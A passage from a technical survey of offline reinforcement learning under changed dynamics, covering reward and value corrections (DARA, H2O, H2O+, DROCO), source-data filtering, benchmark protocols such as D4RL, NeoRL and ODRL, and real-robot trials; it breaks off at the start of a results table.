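If *q* were also 0.2, the correction would be zero. The step would be rarer in the target data, but its outcome would be just as likely there. A single classifier would penalise the step only because it is rare, much as ordinary pessimism does.

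Summed over an episode, the corrections equal the log of the ratio between the probability of the whole state sequence in the target and its probability in the source, given the same actions. Five steps with a correction of −1.39 each mean the sequence is about a thousand times less likely in the target than in the source.

DARA applies the same correction to a fixed source dataset. It multiplies the log ratio by 0.1 and clips the penalty to between -10 and 10, so the reward in the example above falls by only 0.14. Liu and colleagues report that, with modest amounts of target data, DARA did better than earlier offline methods both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

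The correction penalizes simulated outcomes that are unlikely in the target environment, but it doesn't account for what would happen there instead. A simulated landing can receive the same penalty whether the real robot would wobble slightly or fall.

If the simulator is deterministic, any difference between the two domains at a given step makes the simulated next state impossible in the target, so the true correction is minus infinity. In practice the classifiers' estimates are finite, so the size of the penalty depends partly on how well they distinguish the simulated next state from the target's.

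### Distrusting the simulator where it is wrong

Niu, Sharma and colleagues, in *When to Trust Your Simulator* (2022), apply the correction to the Q-function. Their method is H2O, short for hybrid offline-and-online reinforcement learning. The policy acts in the simulator throughout training, and the Q-function learns from both the resulting transitions *B* and a fixed real dataset 𝒟. Training minimises

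$$\alpha\left(\log \sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\delta^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{B}\left[\frac{P_{\text{real}}}{P_{\text{sim}}}\,\delta^2\right]$$

Here δ is the Bellman error, the difference between a Q-value and its training target, and α sets the strength of the first term.

The first term comes from CQL, with an added weight ω(*s*, *a*). This weight is the dynamics gap, a normalised KL divergence between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one. The term lowers Q-values on simulated steps in proportion to this gap and raises them on real data. If two simulated steps have the same Q-value and gaps of 0.8 and 0.2, the first receives four times as much downward pressure.

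The last term uses the ratio that DARC's classifiers estimate. A simulated outcome that is a quarter as likely in reality as in the simulator gets a quarter of the weight in the Bellman error, so it affects the Q-function less.

Unlike CQL's penalty, H2O's lowers the value of steps that the simulator gets wrong, however many copies of them the simulator has produced.

### A less conservative version

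*H2O+* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which shares a lead author with the H2O paper, argues that H2O's CQL penalty is too conservative because it discourages the policy from exploring the simulator. It also argues that estimating the explicit dynamics gap ω takes a lot of computation and is prone to error.

H2O+ drops the CQL penalty and the explicit gap. It learns a state value *V* from real data alone, using IQL's asymmetric average, and mixes a little of it into every training target:

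$$r + \gamma\left[\lambda V(s') + (1-\lambda)\left(Q(s',a') - \beta \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right)\right]$$

The action *a′* comes from the current policy, and the term with β encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for varying its actions. All the main experiments set λ = 0.1, so the real data has only a mild influence on the target. For example, if the real-data value of the next state is 50 and the ordinary estimate is 80, the mixture is 77 before the exploration bonus. H2O+ keeps the probability ratio that reduces the weight of unrealistic simulated outcomes.

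An ablation on HalfCheetah suggests that this ratio matters much more than mixing in the real-data value. H2O+ had a return of 6,861 with both. Without the real-data value, the return was 6,738, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Without the ratio, it fell to 5,579.

### Tests in simulation

For the simulated tests, Niu, Ji and colleagues treated the ordinary MuJoCo simulator as the real world and D4RL's datasets as real recordings. They built deliberately wrong simulators to go with them. Some had double gravity or 30 percent of the normal friction, and others gave the robot thighs of the wrong size, noisy joints or a torso four times too long. The table shows returns in the ordinary simulator, averaged over nine wrong simulators for HalfCheetah and seven for the walker, with five seeds each.

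| Method | Data used | HalfCheetah medium-replay | HalfCheetah medium | Walker2d medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Simulator | 4,594 | 4,594 | 1,865 |
| CQL | Real | 5,774 | 6,066 | 3,261 |
| IQL | Real | 5,207 | 5,605 | 3,390 |
| DARC | Both | 5,863 | 6,054 | 1,624 |
| H2O | Both | 6,573 | 6,896 | 2,738 |
| H2O+ | Both | 6,947 | 7,187 | 3,596 |

On HalfCheetah, the wrong simulators were clearly useful. H2O+ scored about 20 percent higher than the better of the two offline methods. On the walker, H2O+ scored only 6 percent higher, and H2O did worse than both offline methods. Adding a wrong simulator to the real data can therefore hurt performance.

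DARC's average combines very different scores. With HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, it scored 9,058 when the simulator's only fault was soft feet, compared with 7,068 for H2O+. With the long torso, it scored 45 and H2O+ scored 6,718. Reward correction therefore looks attractive when the simulator is already close to reality, but an engineer would need some way to check that first.

The advantage of H2O+ over H2O also shrank as the simulator got worse. At 1.25 times normal gravity, H2O+ earned 7,165 and H2O 6,846. At three times normal gravity, they were nearly equal, at 6,135 and 6,171 respectively.

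### A robot on two wheels

Niu, Ji and colleagues also tested the methods on a real robot with a body of about 12 kilograms and two legs, each ending in a wheel. The robot had to balance on a furry carpet, which sagged under its weight in ways the simulator didn't reproduce. The policy used the body's forward tilt, the robot's displacement and how fast each was changing to set the wheels' torque. A person drove the robot to record 16,588 real transitions.

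In the first task the robot had to stand still. With the SAC, DARC and H2O policies, it fell within 3 seconds. The H2O+ and IQL policies kept it upright for more than 30 seconds, but with IQL it drifted by as much as 1.6 metres, while with H2O+ it stayed within 0.2 metres of its starting point.

In the second task the robot had to roll forward at 0.2 metres per second. Only H2O+ did so. IQL kept its balance but rolled backwards and shook for over 7 seconds, and the other three fell within 4 seconds.

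IQL, the only policy here trained on robot data alone, did far better with 90 seconds of driving data than SAC did with unlimited simulation. The simulator helped only H2O+, mainly by improving its precision. H2O and DARC had access to the same real recordings but still fell. However, the experiment tested only one robot, the same one that had supplied the data and in the same condition, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials behind each result.

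### When two sources are worse than one

*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) is an independent test of hybrid methods. The benchmark combines D4RL-style data with simulators that have the wrong physics, hide or distort some readings, or add noise to actions. It also includes flawed datasets, which matter a lot.

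Linial and colleagues added a simple hybrid baseline called HyMOPO. MOPO learns a model of the dynamics from scratch, whereas HyMOPO learns only how to correct the simulator:

$$s' = s'_{\text{sim}} + f(s,a)$$

If the simulator predicts that a knee will bend by 4 degrees and the recording shows 3, the network *f* learns to output −1. Training then proceeds as in MOPO, with short imagined rollouts in the corrected simulator. The correction should be easier to learn than the whole dynamics when the simulator is roughly right, but it is about as hard to learn when the simulator is useless.

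The table gives HalfCheetah scores with a simulator that has double gravity. The offline column shows the best of MOPO, TD3+BC and IQL.

| Dataset | SAC, simulator only | Best offline method | H2O | HyMOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.1 | 36.2 (MOPO) | 36.7 | 36.1 |
| Medium | 35.1 | 66.1 (MOPO) | 51.0 | 72.9 |
| Medium-replay | 35.1 | 67.8 (MOPO) | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| Medium-expert | 35.1 | 94.3 (IQL) | 41.2 | 95.1 |

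HyMOPO clearly beats the best offline method on only one of four datasets, but it is more dependable than any single offline method. MOPO scored 49.2 on the medium-expert data and IQL scored 48.5 on the medium data, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

HyMOPO achieved this without penalizing uncertainty. Linial and colleagues set MOPO's penalty to zero on HalfCheetah and limited rollouts to five steps. A corrected simulator may leave fewer large errors for a policy to exploit, but the short rollouts also limit how far errors can build up.

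With poor data, a hybrid method can score lower than a policy trained only in the simulator. SAC scored 65.9 when trained only in a simulator with a friction error. With random recordings added, HyMOPO scored 40.0 and H2O scored 30.4. HyMOPO starts each five-step rollout from a recorded state, so with random data it probably trains near states where the robot is flailing and never practises running.

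The same thing happened with better data. When the simulator's physics were right but its observations left out one minor reading, SAC scored 83.3 using the simulator alone. HyMOPO and H2O, which also used the medium dataset, scored 76.1 and 58.9.

### Recordings that leave out what the operator saw

The largest failures came from hidden confounding, in which whoever produced the data acted on information that the data doesn't contain. Suppose a person driving a robot over carpet can see which patches are difficult, but the robot's sensors can't detect them. Two thirds of the patches are easy. A firm push succeeds half the time on easy patches and a quarter of the time on difficult ones. A gentle push succeeds a third of the time on easy patches and a sixth of the time on difficult ones. The firm push is better on both, but the driver uses it only on difficult patches.

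In the recordings, firm pushes then succeed 25 percent of the time and gentle ones 33 percent (the rates come from an abstract example by Linial and colleagues). An offline learner picks the gentle push, and more recordings would only increase its confidence in that choice. Pessimism about actions that are rare in the data does not help, because both pushes are common.

Linial and colleagues created these datasets by letting a policy act on the correct states, then hiding a reading or adding noise in the recorded states. With high noise in the medium dataset and double gravity in the simulator, HyMOPO's score fell from 72.9 to 9.8 and H2O's from 51.0 to 17.3. SAC, which used the same faulty simulator but none of the data, scored higher than both, at 35.1.

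Linial and colleagues attribute these losses to confounding, but noise also makes the dynamics harder to learn. This second effect appears to have been large. On the same noisy recordings, the score of MOPO, which depends on a learned dynamics model, fell from 66.1 to −0.1, while that of TD3+BC, which has no such model, fell only from 48.3 to 41.0.

### Filtering source transitions

If the source is a fixed dataset, another option is to discard the transitions that don't fit the target. BOSA, from 2024, estimates the target dynamics and updates its Q-function only on transitions whose next state is likely enough under that estimate. IGDF, also from 2024, trains a network to score how well a next state matches the target data, and keeps the highest-scoring share of the source transitions. OTDF, from 2025, finds the source transitions closest to the target dataset using optimal transport, which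 matches two sets of points at the lowest total distance. It keeps those transitions and gives the nearest the most weight. It also keeps the policy close to the target's behaviour policy.

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* compares these filters with DARA and with plain pooling. It covers four robots and four grades of data. The source datasets hold about a million transitions each and the target datasets a tenth of the usual D4RL amount. In one set of tests, some joints of the source robot could barely rotate. In the other, some of its body parts were the wrong size. These are average scores over the 16 datasets in each set:

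| Method | Use of source data | Restricted joints | Altered body |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | Pooled | 49.4 | 50.2 |
| IQL | Pooled | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| DARA | Corrected rewards | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| BOSA | Filtered | 48.4 | 43.9 |
| IGDF | Filtered | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| OTDF | Filtered | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| DROCO (the paper's own method) | Worst-case values | 69.1 | 72.9 |

DARA's averages are almost identical to those of pooled IQL, so its correction seems not to have helped here. BOSA did considerably worse than pooled IQL. Pooling is therefore a stronger baseline than we would expect from the argument against it, at least with IQL. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the target data alone, so we can't tell from it how much any of these methods gained from the source data.

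The benefit of filtering depends on the data. With restricted joints, OTDF averaged 96.8 on the four expert datasets, compared with 78.4 for pooled IQL. But on the four medium-replay datasets, OTDF averaged 23.0, compared with 30.4 for pooled IQL.

OTDF's measure of distance may explain part of this. It compares the state, action and next state together, so a source transition can look distant because the target data contains no similar posture, even if the physics are the same. A filter like this may discard recoveries from a stumble, which could be the most useful source data. DARA's second classifier is meant to avoid this problem.

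### A target that changes again

All these methods prepare a policy for the target as it was when the data was recorded. A real robot may wear afterwards, so this comparison also included tests of later changes. A Hopper policy was trained with IGDF on full expert datasets from the normal robot and from one with restricted joints, then tested on the normal robot with its joints restricted. The policy lost 40.9 percent of its performance under a medium restriction and 72.4 percent under a severe one.

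With a tenth of the target data, the losses were larger at every level, as they were for the body changes described earlier. The researchers think a policy trained on little target data overfits to the dynamics in that data. They didn't test a policy trained only on target data, so the result doesn't show that adding source data made the policy more fragile.

Their remedy is DROCO (dual-robust cross-domain offline reinforcement learning). It applies the ordinary training target to target transitions and a robust Bellman operator to source transitions. The uncertainty set uses Wasserstein distance, and the researchers replace the search over dynamics with a search over next states. For a source transition, the training target becomes

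$$r + \gamma \min_{\bar{s}\,:\, d(\bar{s},s') \le \epsilon} V(\bar{s})$$

where *V* is the value of the best action that the data supports and *d* is the distance between two states. If the recorded landing is worth 60 and the worst landing within ε of it is worth 35, the learner uses 35. It needs only the recorded next state, not the simulator's equations.

The two searches differ, although the paper describes them as equivalent. A Wasserstein set limits the *average* distance that probability moves, so it allows a small chance of a large change. Suppose a landing is worth 60, the worst landing within a distance of 1 is worth 55, and a fall worth 0 lies at a distance of 10. A set of radius 1 permits a 10 percent chance of that fall, which gives an expected value of 54. DROCO's search over nearby states gives 55, so it protects against small shifts in every outcome but not against rare, large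 ones.

### One radius for two gaps

The radius ε has to cover both the difference between source and target and any later change in the target, so a more accurate simulator leaves more of it for changes such as wear. Suppose the simulated walker lands upright, the real one lands leaning 3 degrees forward, and ε is 5 degrees. The real landing could then shift by another 2 degrees in either direction and stay within the set. The theorem guarantees that the policy's return after such a shift is at least its estimated value.

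A larger radius also makes the estimates more pessimistic. If *K* is the fastest rate at which the Q-function changes with the state, the estimate can fall below the true value by up to 2γε*K*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this limit is 198ε*K*.

DROCO's practical algorithm uses an ensemble of seven dynamics models, trained on the target data, instead of a fixed radius. Each model predicts the next state for a source transition. The algorithm takes the lowest value among these predicted states, and a setting β controls how far the training target moves towards it from the value of the recorded next state. If the recorded next state has a value of 60 and the lowest predicted value is 40, the target uses 40 when β is 1 and 50 when β is 0.5. DROCO also limits the influence of very large Bellman errors on source data.

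This changes what the method protects against. As with other ensembles, the spread of the predictions reflects epistemic uncertainty, not how much a robot might wear down, so most of the margin for later changes should disappear when target data is plentiful. The theorem's guarantee for a chosen radius therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm the researchers ran.

### DROCO's results under later changes

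DROCO nevertheless held up better than the filters in the tests. The researchers trained on HalfCheetah expert data, with a source robot whose back thigh could barely rotate. These are the percentages of performance that each policy lost when they altered the target robot:

| Change at test time | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild restriction of joints | 19.3 | Over 50 | Over 50 |
| Mild change of body shape | 42.1 | 62.4 | 78.9 |
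| Strongest adversarial shift of the next state | 37.9 | 73.6 | 84.0 |

Under the adversarial shift, DROCO scored about 42 and OTDF about 21, so DROCO's smaller percentage loss was not just a result of OTDF's higher starting score (79.6 against 67.4). On the walker, the same attack cut DROCO's score by 23.4 percent, from 106.0 to 81.2, and OTDF's by 55.9 percent.

DROCO held up better under restricted joints than under a changed body. The researchers suggest that this is because the source robot also had a restricted joint, whereas none of the data came from a robot with a different body. If so, training on a simulator's errors can help when they resemble the faults that a robot later develops. OTDF and IGDF trained on the same source data and lost more performance, so the data can't fully explain DROCO's advantage.

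The researchers chose β separately for each dataset, usually at 1 or below. Fixing it at 1 for every dataset slightly lowered scores in the unchanged target and marginally improved robustness to altered dynamics. This is close to the missing experiment on pessimism under changed physics, and it suggests that more caution helps a little. However, the penalty applies only to source data, and the lower starting scores make the small improvement hard to interpret.

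DROCO's success is also limited to walking and running robots. Neither it nor the methods it was compared with achieved meaningful scores on mazes or a robot hand. *ODRL* (2024), a benchmark for transfer between different dynamics, had already identified these tasks as especially difficult.

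## Why standard benchmarks rarely reveal deployment failures

The standard test of an offline method involves no change to the simulator, so for most of the experiments so far, researchers had to alter one themselves. Researchers typically train a policy on D4RL recordings, run it in the simulator that produced them, and report the normalised score. That score can rank policies in the wrong order for deployment. In Ayabe and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, training on expert data gave better results than training on medium data when the motors worked, but far worse results under the most damaging faults.

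### Why papers test in the simulator behind the data

Benchmarks usually test an offline policy in the environment that produced its training data, because the problem is defined that way. The learner has to use recordings from one environment to find the policy with the highest expected return in that same environment. A test in any other environment would measure something outside that objective.

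Benchmarks also use a simulator because recordings alone don't show how well a new policy would do. The new policy favours different actions from the behaviour policy and may take some that nobody recorded. When Fu and colleagues designed D4RL, they considered testing on a real system, but such tests are hard to standardise and share. They also considered off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from another policy's data, but it wasn't reliable enough. They point to a 2017 advertising competition that relied on it. The dataset was unusually large, but the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. A simulator gives an accurate score with little effort, and a single number per dataset makes papers easy to compare.

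Fu and colleagues wanted the benchmark to reflect the challenges of real applications, be widely accessible with a clear protocol, and include both easy and hard tasks. Its realism is mostly in the data, which includes recordings of people, hand-written controllers and agents pursuing other goals. They list random environments and very large action spaces among its omissions, but not a change of physics between recording and deployment.

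### Unfamiliar states in a familiar world

D4RL tests whether a policy can cope with unfamiliar states. In one of its kitchen datasets, no recording shows the robot arm completing the whole task, which includes opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The policy has to combine parts of different recordings, and may face kitchen arrangements that aren't in the data. But the physics is the same as in the recordings, so the microwave door, for example, opens the same way.

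*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) investigated how much unfamiliar states limit performance. An offline policy can do badly because its Q-function is wrong, because training makes poor use of a good Q-function, or because the policy chooses bad actions in states missing from the data.

To compare the effects of learning the Q-function and turning it into a policy, one study separately varied the amount of data used for each step, across 15,488 training runs. The rule for turning the Q-function into a policy often mattered more than the rule for learning it. On a walker dataset collected by exploratory policies, weighted cloning, IQL's usual rule, averaged a score of 99, while a rule like TD3+BC's averaged 191 with the same Q-functions.

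To study the third cause, they measured how far a policy's actions were from those of an expert π\*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\left[(\pi(s) - \pi^*(s))^2\right]$$

Here *d* is the distribution of states over which they took the average. They used three:

- *Training error* uses the states in the training data.
- *Validation error* uses held-out states from the same dataset.
- *Evaluation error* uses the states that the policy itself reaches when it runs.

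IQL was trained offline on six D4RL tasks (two ant mazes, a kitchen, and a robot hand with a pen, a hammer and a door), then continued learning online, with eight seeds per task. In many of these environments, online experience reduced only the evaluation error, and the training and validation errors often stayed completely flat while the policy improved. Evaluation error was also the best predictor of performance.

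Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already do about as well as they can on states like those in the data, and that performance depends mainly on how the policy generalises to the states it reaches. But an error that stays flat can still be large, so the curves alone don't show that the policies had learned all they could from the data. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can also mislead when very different actions are equally good, but they found that evaluation error correlated strongly with performance.

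Another of their experiments shows why held-out recordings are a poor substitute for running the policy. They trained two policies by cloning to steer an ant through a maze. One received the ant's ordinary position coordinates, and the other received a reversible transformation of them, which contained the same information. The policies had nearly identical training and validation errors, but one performed much better because it had a lower evaluation error.

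Broader data helped. Park and colleagues recorded expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. Noisier recordings contain worse actions but cover more states, and performance generally improved with coverage. They also improved many policies at test time by adjusting each action slightly in the direction that raised its Q-value:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

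This correction relies on a Q-function learned under the nominal dynamics. On ice, it could push the action in the wrong direction.

All of these tests used an unchanged environment, where the expert's action remained the right one. A walking policy could copy an expert suited to dry floors in every posture, with zero evaluation error, and still fall on ice because the expert would fall too. The D4RL score and Park and colleagues' error measure would not reveal this weakness unless researchers changed the simulator or the expert.

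### Tuning in the test simulator

Small changes to an offline method's settings, such as the strength of the penalty, can make a large difference to its performance. Researchers can try ten values in the simulator and publish the best result, but an engineer who has only recordings can't test values this way.

Fu and colleagues warned that tuning on the tested task leads to over-optimistic expectations, so they divided D4RL's tasks into training tasks for tuning and evaluation tasks for final scores. Later work still often tunes on the tested task, as Ni and colleagues did with NEUBAY. Park and colleagues chose the best policy-extraction setting separately for each amount of data. This is a reasonable way to find out what a method can achieve, but it overstates the performance an engineer would get.

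Chance alone can inflate a tuned score. Suppose ten settings all have a true score of 60, and measured scores have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten measured scores will average about 68. Retesting the chosen setting on new seeds would remove this error, but it wouldn't help an engineer find a good setting when their true scores differ.

In *NeoRL*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested whether recordings could replace the simulator for this purpose. They used fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which learns a Q-function for a finished policy from the recordings and averages its values over recorded states. For each of nine walker datasets, they applied FQE to policies from several algorithms, with different settings and at different stages in the second half of training. They then ran the policies in the simulator to find their true returns.

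The candidate that FQE ranked first scored 0.09 on average, on a scale from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best, while a random choice would have averaged 0.43. It was worse than the average candidate on all nine datasets, and FQE's ranking had almost no correlation with the true one. Extrapolation error may explain this, since FQE also has to estimate values for actions that the data doesn't contain.

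This result covers only one estimator on one robot, and better estimators may exist. But it casts doubt on any published score that depends on tuning in the test simulator. Even if the method can reach that score, an engineer who follows the same procedure with only recorded data may end up with a much worse policy.

Even perfect fitted Q evaluation (FQE) wouldn't show how a policy performs under changed physics, because it estimates returns under the dynamics in the recorded data. If one policy scores 100 on a dry floor and 30 on ice, and another scores 95 and 80, perfect estimates from dry-floor data would rank the first policy higher.

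### Narrower data and harder tasks

NeoRL addresses several ways in which earlier benchmarks were easier than real applications. Its data comes from policies that achieve about 25, 50 or 75 percent of an expert's return, in sets of 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes. Besides the three MuJoCo robots, its tasks include an industrial control problem, stock trading and energy storage in buildings. Each dataset has a smaller test set, collected with a different policy, so researchers can practise choosing a policy before deployment.

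Benchmark data often comes from a controller with random noise added for variety, which makes the controller perform worse. A company that already has the controller would run it without the noise, so Qin and colleagues used the noiseless controller as their baseline. On NeoRL's smallest high-quality Hopper dataset, the noisy controller scored 1,551 and the noiseless one 2,294. CQL scored 2,207 and BCQ 2,072, so both improved on the data but not on the existing controller. Across all 51 datasets, the offline methods failed to beat behaviour cloning in 153 of 306 comparisons, even after tuning in the test simulator.

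In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added problems they had met while applying offline learning in practice. Actions take effect after a delay, outside factors the policy can't control affect the next state, and some safety constraints are hard to check while the policy is acting. The data is also extremely conservative, like the records of a control system already in service. Across seven tasks with one dataset each, current methods often struggled to outperform the behaviour policy.

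Newer methods have made progress on these tasks. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the best result on four of the seven datasets and the highest total score. The strongest older method in its comparison was TD3+BC, from 2021.

Both benchmarks make the tasks harder without changing the conditions between data collection and testing. NeoRL-2 supplies an evaluation simulator for each task, and a learner can discover a delay from the data if it is present in both the recordings and the test. This doesn't test how a policy handles a delay that first appears after deployment. Conservative data does make the test more relevant to deployment, since a policy trained on it has probably seen few recoveries, but a score in the original simulator gives little indication of how often the policy will need to recover.

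D4RL-style scoring remains common. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) uses NeoRL's three robots, with 1,000 episodes for each dataset, and reports results using the same normalised score as for D4RL.

### Benchmarks that change the physics

*ODRL* does change the world between source and target. For each of four robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), it provides 20 altered versions of the locomotion task:

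- *Friction* is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its normal value.
- *Gravity* takes the same four multiples.
- *Kinematic changes* restrict how far a joint can rotate. There are two choices of joint and three levels of severity.
- *Morphology changes* alter the size of a limb or the torso, again with two choices and three levels.

The benchmark has 80 locomotion tasks, and combining each with D4RL's six grades of source data gives 480 combinations. It also includes altered mazes and robot hands. For every task, it provides reference returns for a random policy and an expert, which could help show whether a low score reflects a fragile policy or a harder task.

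The main comparison covered 16 of the 80 locomotion tasks, with learners that could act in both the source and target environments. No method did best across all types of task, and training ordinary SAC on the pooled source and target data worked surprisingly well on many of them. In two other tasks, which used D4RL source data, better source data didn't always lead to a better target score. The size of a change also didn't reliably predict its difficulty, as nearly all methods did well on an ant with severely restricted ankles.

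The researchers also compared each method's return in the source with its return in the target, on one ant task and one walker task, and found no consistent relationship. On the ant with half the normal friction, a method called VGDF did well in the target but poorly in the source, while DARC did the opposite. This is only indirect evidence against the D4RL protocol, because these methods train for the target and have little reason to do well in the source. The result doesn't show how a policy trained on D4RL alone would rank after a change that its training didn't account for.

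ODRL lets the learner train on some data from the target environment before the test. For a locomotion task with an offline target, this is 5,000 transitions, the equivalent of five full episodes. The learner can take 100,000 steps in the target environment when it is online. ODRL therefore measures how well a method uses scarce data from a new environment.

If a walking robot's knee wears out in service, its policy has no training data from that condition. To measure how well a policy copes with such a change, a benchmark has to freeze the policy before introducing the change. RobustRLlib, from Chen and colleagues, does this with 273 combinations of task and disturbance, including changes to sensors, commands, physics and delays. Delay alone cut Hopper's score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot falls if its corrections arrive late. Only one of the six other libraries and benchmarks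 in the researchers' comparison tests delays. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers even more tasks, with over 60 to which researchers can add disturbances of different types and frequencies.

| Benchmark | Does the world change after recording? | Target data for training? | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | No | Not applicable | Learning from varied data |
| NeoRL | No | Not applicable | Learning from narrow, limited data |
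| NeoRL-2 | Not by design | Not applicable | Coping with delays and disturbances already present in the task |
| ODRL | Yes | Yes, a little | Adapting with scarce target data |
| RobustRLlib | Yes | No, for offline methods | Coping with an unannounced change |

A method can do well on one of the last two tests and badly on the other. One that uses target data to filter source transitions can't do so when the change is unexpected, because it has no target data. A very cautious fixed policy may still work after an unexpected change, but make poor use of five episodes of new data. Researchers could also use ODRL's altered simulators to test how policies handle unexpected changes, by training on D4RL and ignoring the target data.

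### What an informative report would contain

The following made-up results compare two methods on a walker. The standard protocol would report only the first row.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the unchanged simulator | 100 | 90 |
| Average score over all altered settings | 60 | 72 |
| Proportion of score lost | 40% | 20% |
| Worst seed's average over the altered settings | 15 | 65 |

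Method A scores higher than Method B on D4RL, but most engineers would choose Method B for a robot that is likely to change. The score under unchanged conditions is still necessary, because a policy that only stands still might lose almost nothing when the floor becomes slippery.

Researchers should choose the altered settings before seeing any results, or take them from a shared benchmark, so that the choice can't favour their method. They should report results for each setting as well as the average, since a policy can do well with small changes and fail badly at one particular joint stiffness.

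Testing a trained policy under changed physics takes little compute. RobustRLlib's grid of physical changes has 24 settings for each MuJoCo robot. Running 20 episodes of up to 1,000 steps at each setting takes at most 480,000 simulator steps per policy, about half the number of transitions in a typical D4RL dataset.

Calculating the proportion of performance lost requires a sensible zero point. Every return on NeoRL's industrial task is negative, so a percentage of the raw return would be meaningless. Measuring returns relative to that of a random policy solves this in most cases. Training a new expert in each altered setting would also show how much of the loss was unavoidable.

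The worst seed matters because an engineer deploys one policy, not the average of five. An average can hide failed training runs, as EDAC's did on the walker's expert data. Even five seeds can miss failures, since a method that produces a bad policy in one training run out of five still has a 33 percent chance of producing none in five runs. The worst result also tends to get worse as researchers run more seeds, so a fair comparison needs the same number of seeds for each method.

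A policy can also earn a high return while causing damage. In one of RobustRLlib's tests, two policies trained online opened a drawer with a robot arm. Both reached 99.6 percent of full performance, but one stayed within its limit on joint violations in 84 percent of episodes and the other never did. A report should count such violations separately from return wherever they matter.

Researchers should tune a method using only what an engineer would have. The strictest rule would allow only recorded data, though the FQE results suggest that this would lower many scores. Choosing the settings on other tasks and then keeping them fixed, as Fu and colleagues proposed, is a workable compromise. If a method needs altered simulators for tuning, researchers could change gravity for tuning and friction for the reported tests. Using the same changes for both would repeat D4RL's problem with a larger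 set of simulators.

### Can a list of changes represent the real world?

One could object that a better benchmark would only replace one misleading number with several, because no finite set of altered simulators represents the real world. Real robots change in ways that nobody thought to list, and several parts can change together. Ten parameters with nine values each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and a benchmark can test only a tiny fraction of them. *ODRL* acknowledges that its benchmark mainly covers transfer between simulators and that several changes may occur at once in reality.

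Estimating performance between tested conditions is also risky, because a change that looks small may greatly reduce it. RobustRLlib tested a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot commands, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The model kept 95 percent of its normal performance at the largest tested change in gravity, but only 33 percent at the strongest blur. Changes in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, but barely affected performance. A benchmark that included brightness but not blur would have made the model look robust to poor images.

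A method's purpose also does not reliably predict which changes it can handle. Chen and colleagues found that methods designed for one kind of change were not always the best at handling it. For example, an online method designed for false observations also did best when the commands were disturbed.

Any benchmark tests a finite set of conditions, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a policy will work once deployed. That doesn't justify testing only in the unchanged simulator, which covers just one condition. A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a simulated walker falls when its torso is 10 percent heavier, an engineer has good reason not to run the policy on a real robot whose weight may vary by that much. If the walker stays upright, the engineer has ruled out only one way of failing.

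Measurements from real machines can make the list of disturbances to test less arbitrary. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues marked the level of each disturbance they had measured on the real platform. An engineer could do the same for a walking robot by measuring how much its motors weaken in a year and how late its commands arrive, then testing somewhat beyond those values. These tests would still miss changes nobody measured, which only trials on the machine can expose.

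## Trials on real robots

Real robots are subject to disturbances that researchers would have to choose and add in a simulation. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) list several in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*. Sensors are noisy and sometimes wrong, and readings and commands arrive late. A falling battery voltage weakens the motors, abrasion changes the friction, and dust can interfere with the cameras. Two robots of the same model also differ slightly.

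How much of a shift a trial tests depends mostly on where its data came from:

- *Same robot.* The policy runs on the robot that supplied the recordings. Wear, delay and changes in lighting add some shift, but the physics is nearly the same as in the data.
- *Simulator to robot.* The recordings come from a simulator, so the policy meets the whole reality gap at once.
- *New robot or new scene.* The recordings come from one set of robots, objects or places, and the policy has to work with another.

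Most of the trials below used the same robot throughout, so they mainly test whether offline learning works with real data rather than whether it still works after a large change.

### Pushing and lifting a cube

TriFinger is a robot with three arms, each with three motorised joints, around a bowl-shaped arena. Gürtler and colleagues used it for two tasks. In the pushing task, the robot has 15 seconds to move a cube to within 2 centimetres of a target. In the lifting task, it has 30 seconds to pick the cube up and hold it at a target position, within 22 degrees of a target orientation. A trial counts as a success only if the cube is in place at the end. The cameras update the cube's position ten times a second, with a delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds.

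The researchers first trained expert policies online in a simulator that randomly varied friction, sensor noise and pushes on the cube. They then ran the same policies on six real robots and in a second simulator to collect matching pairs of datasets. The *expert* datasets hold 16 hours of pushing and 20 hours of lifting. *Weak and expert* replaces half of the expert episodes with episodes from a weaker policy with noise added to its actions, and *half-expert* contains only the expert half of that set. *Mixed* comes from policies at many stages of training.

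They compared cloning, CQL and IQL with two methods that clone recorded actions but give more weight to those with high estimated value, CRR (critic regularised regression) and AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic). They used five seeds for each method and ran 48 pushing trials or 36 lifting trials per seed on the robots. This gave each combination of method and dataset a large number of trials for hardware, 240 for pushing or 180 for lifting.

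The table gives success rates in percent. The first number in each cell is for policies trained on simulated data and tested in the simulator, and the second is for policies trained on robot data and tested on the robots.

| Task and dataset | Recorded episodes | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
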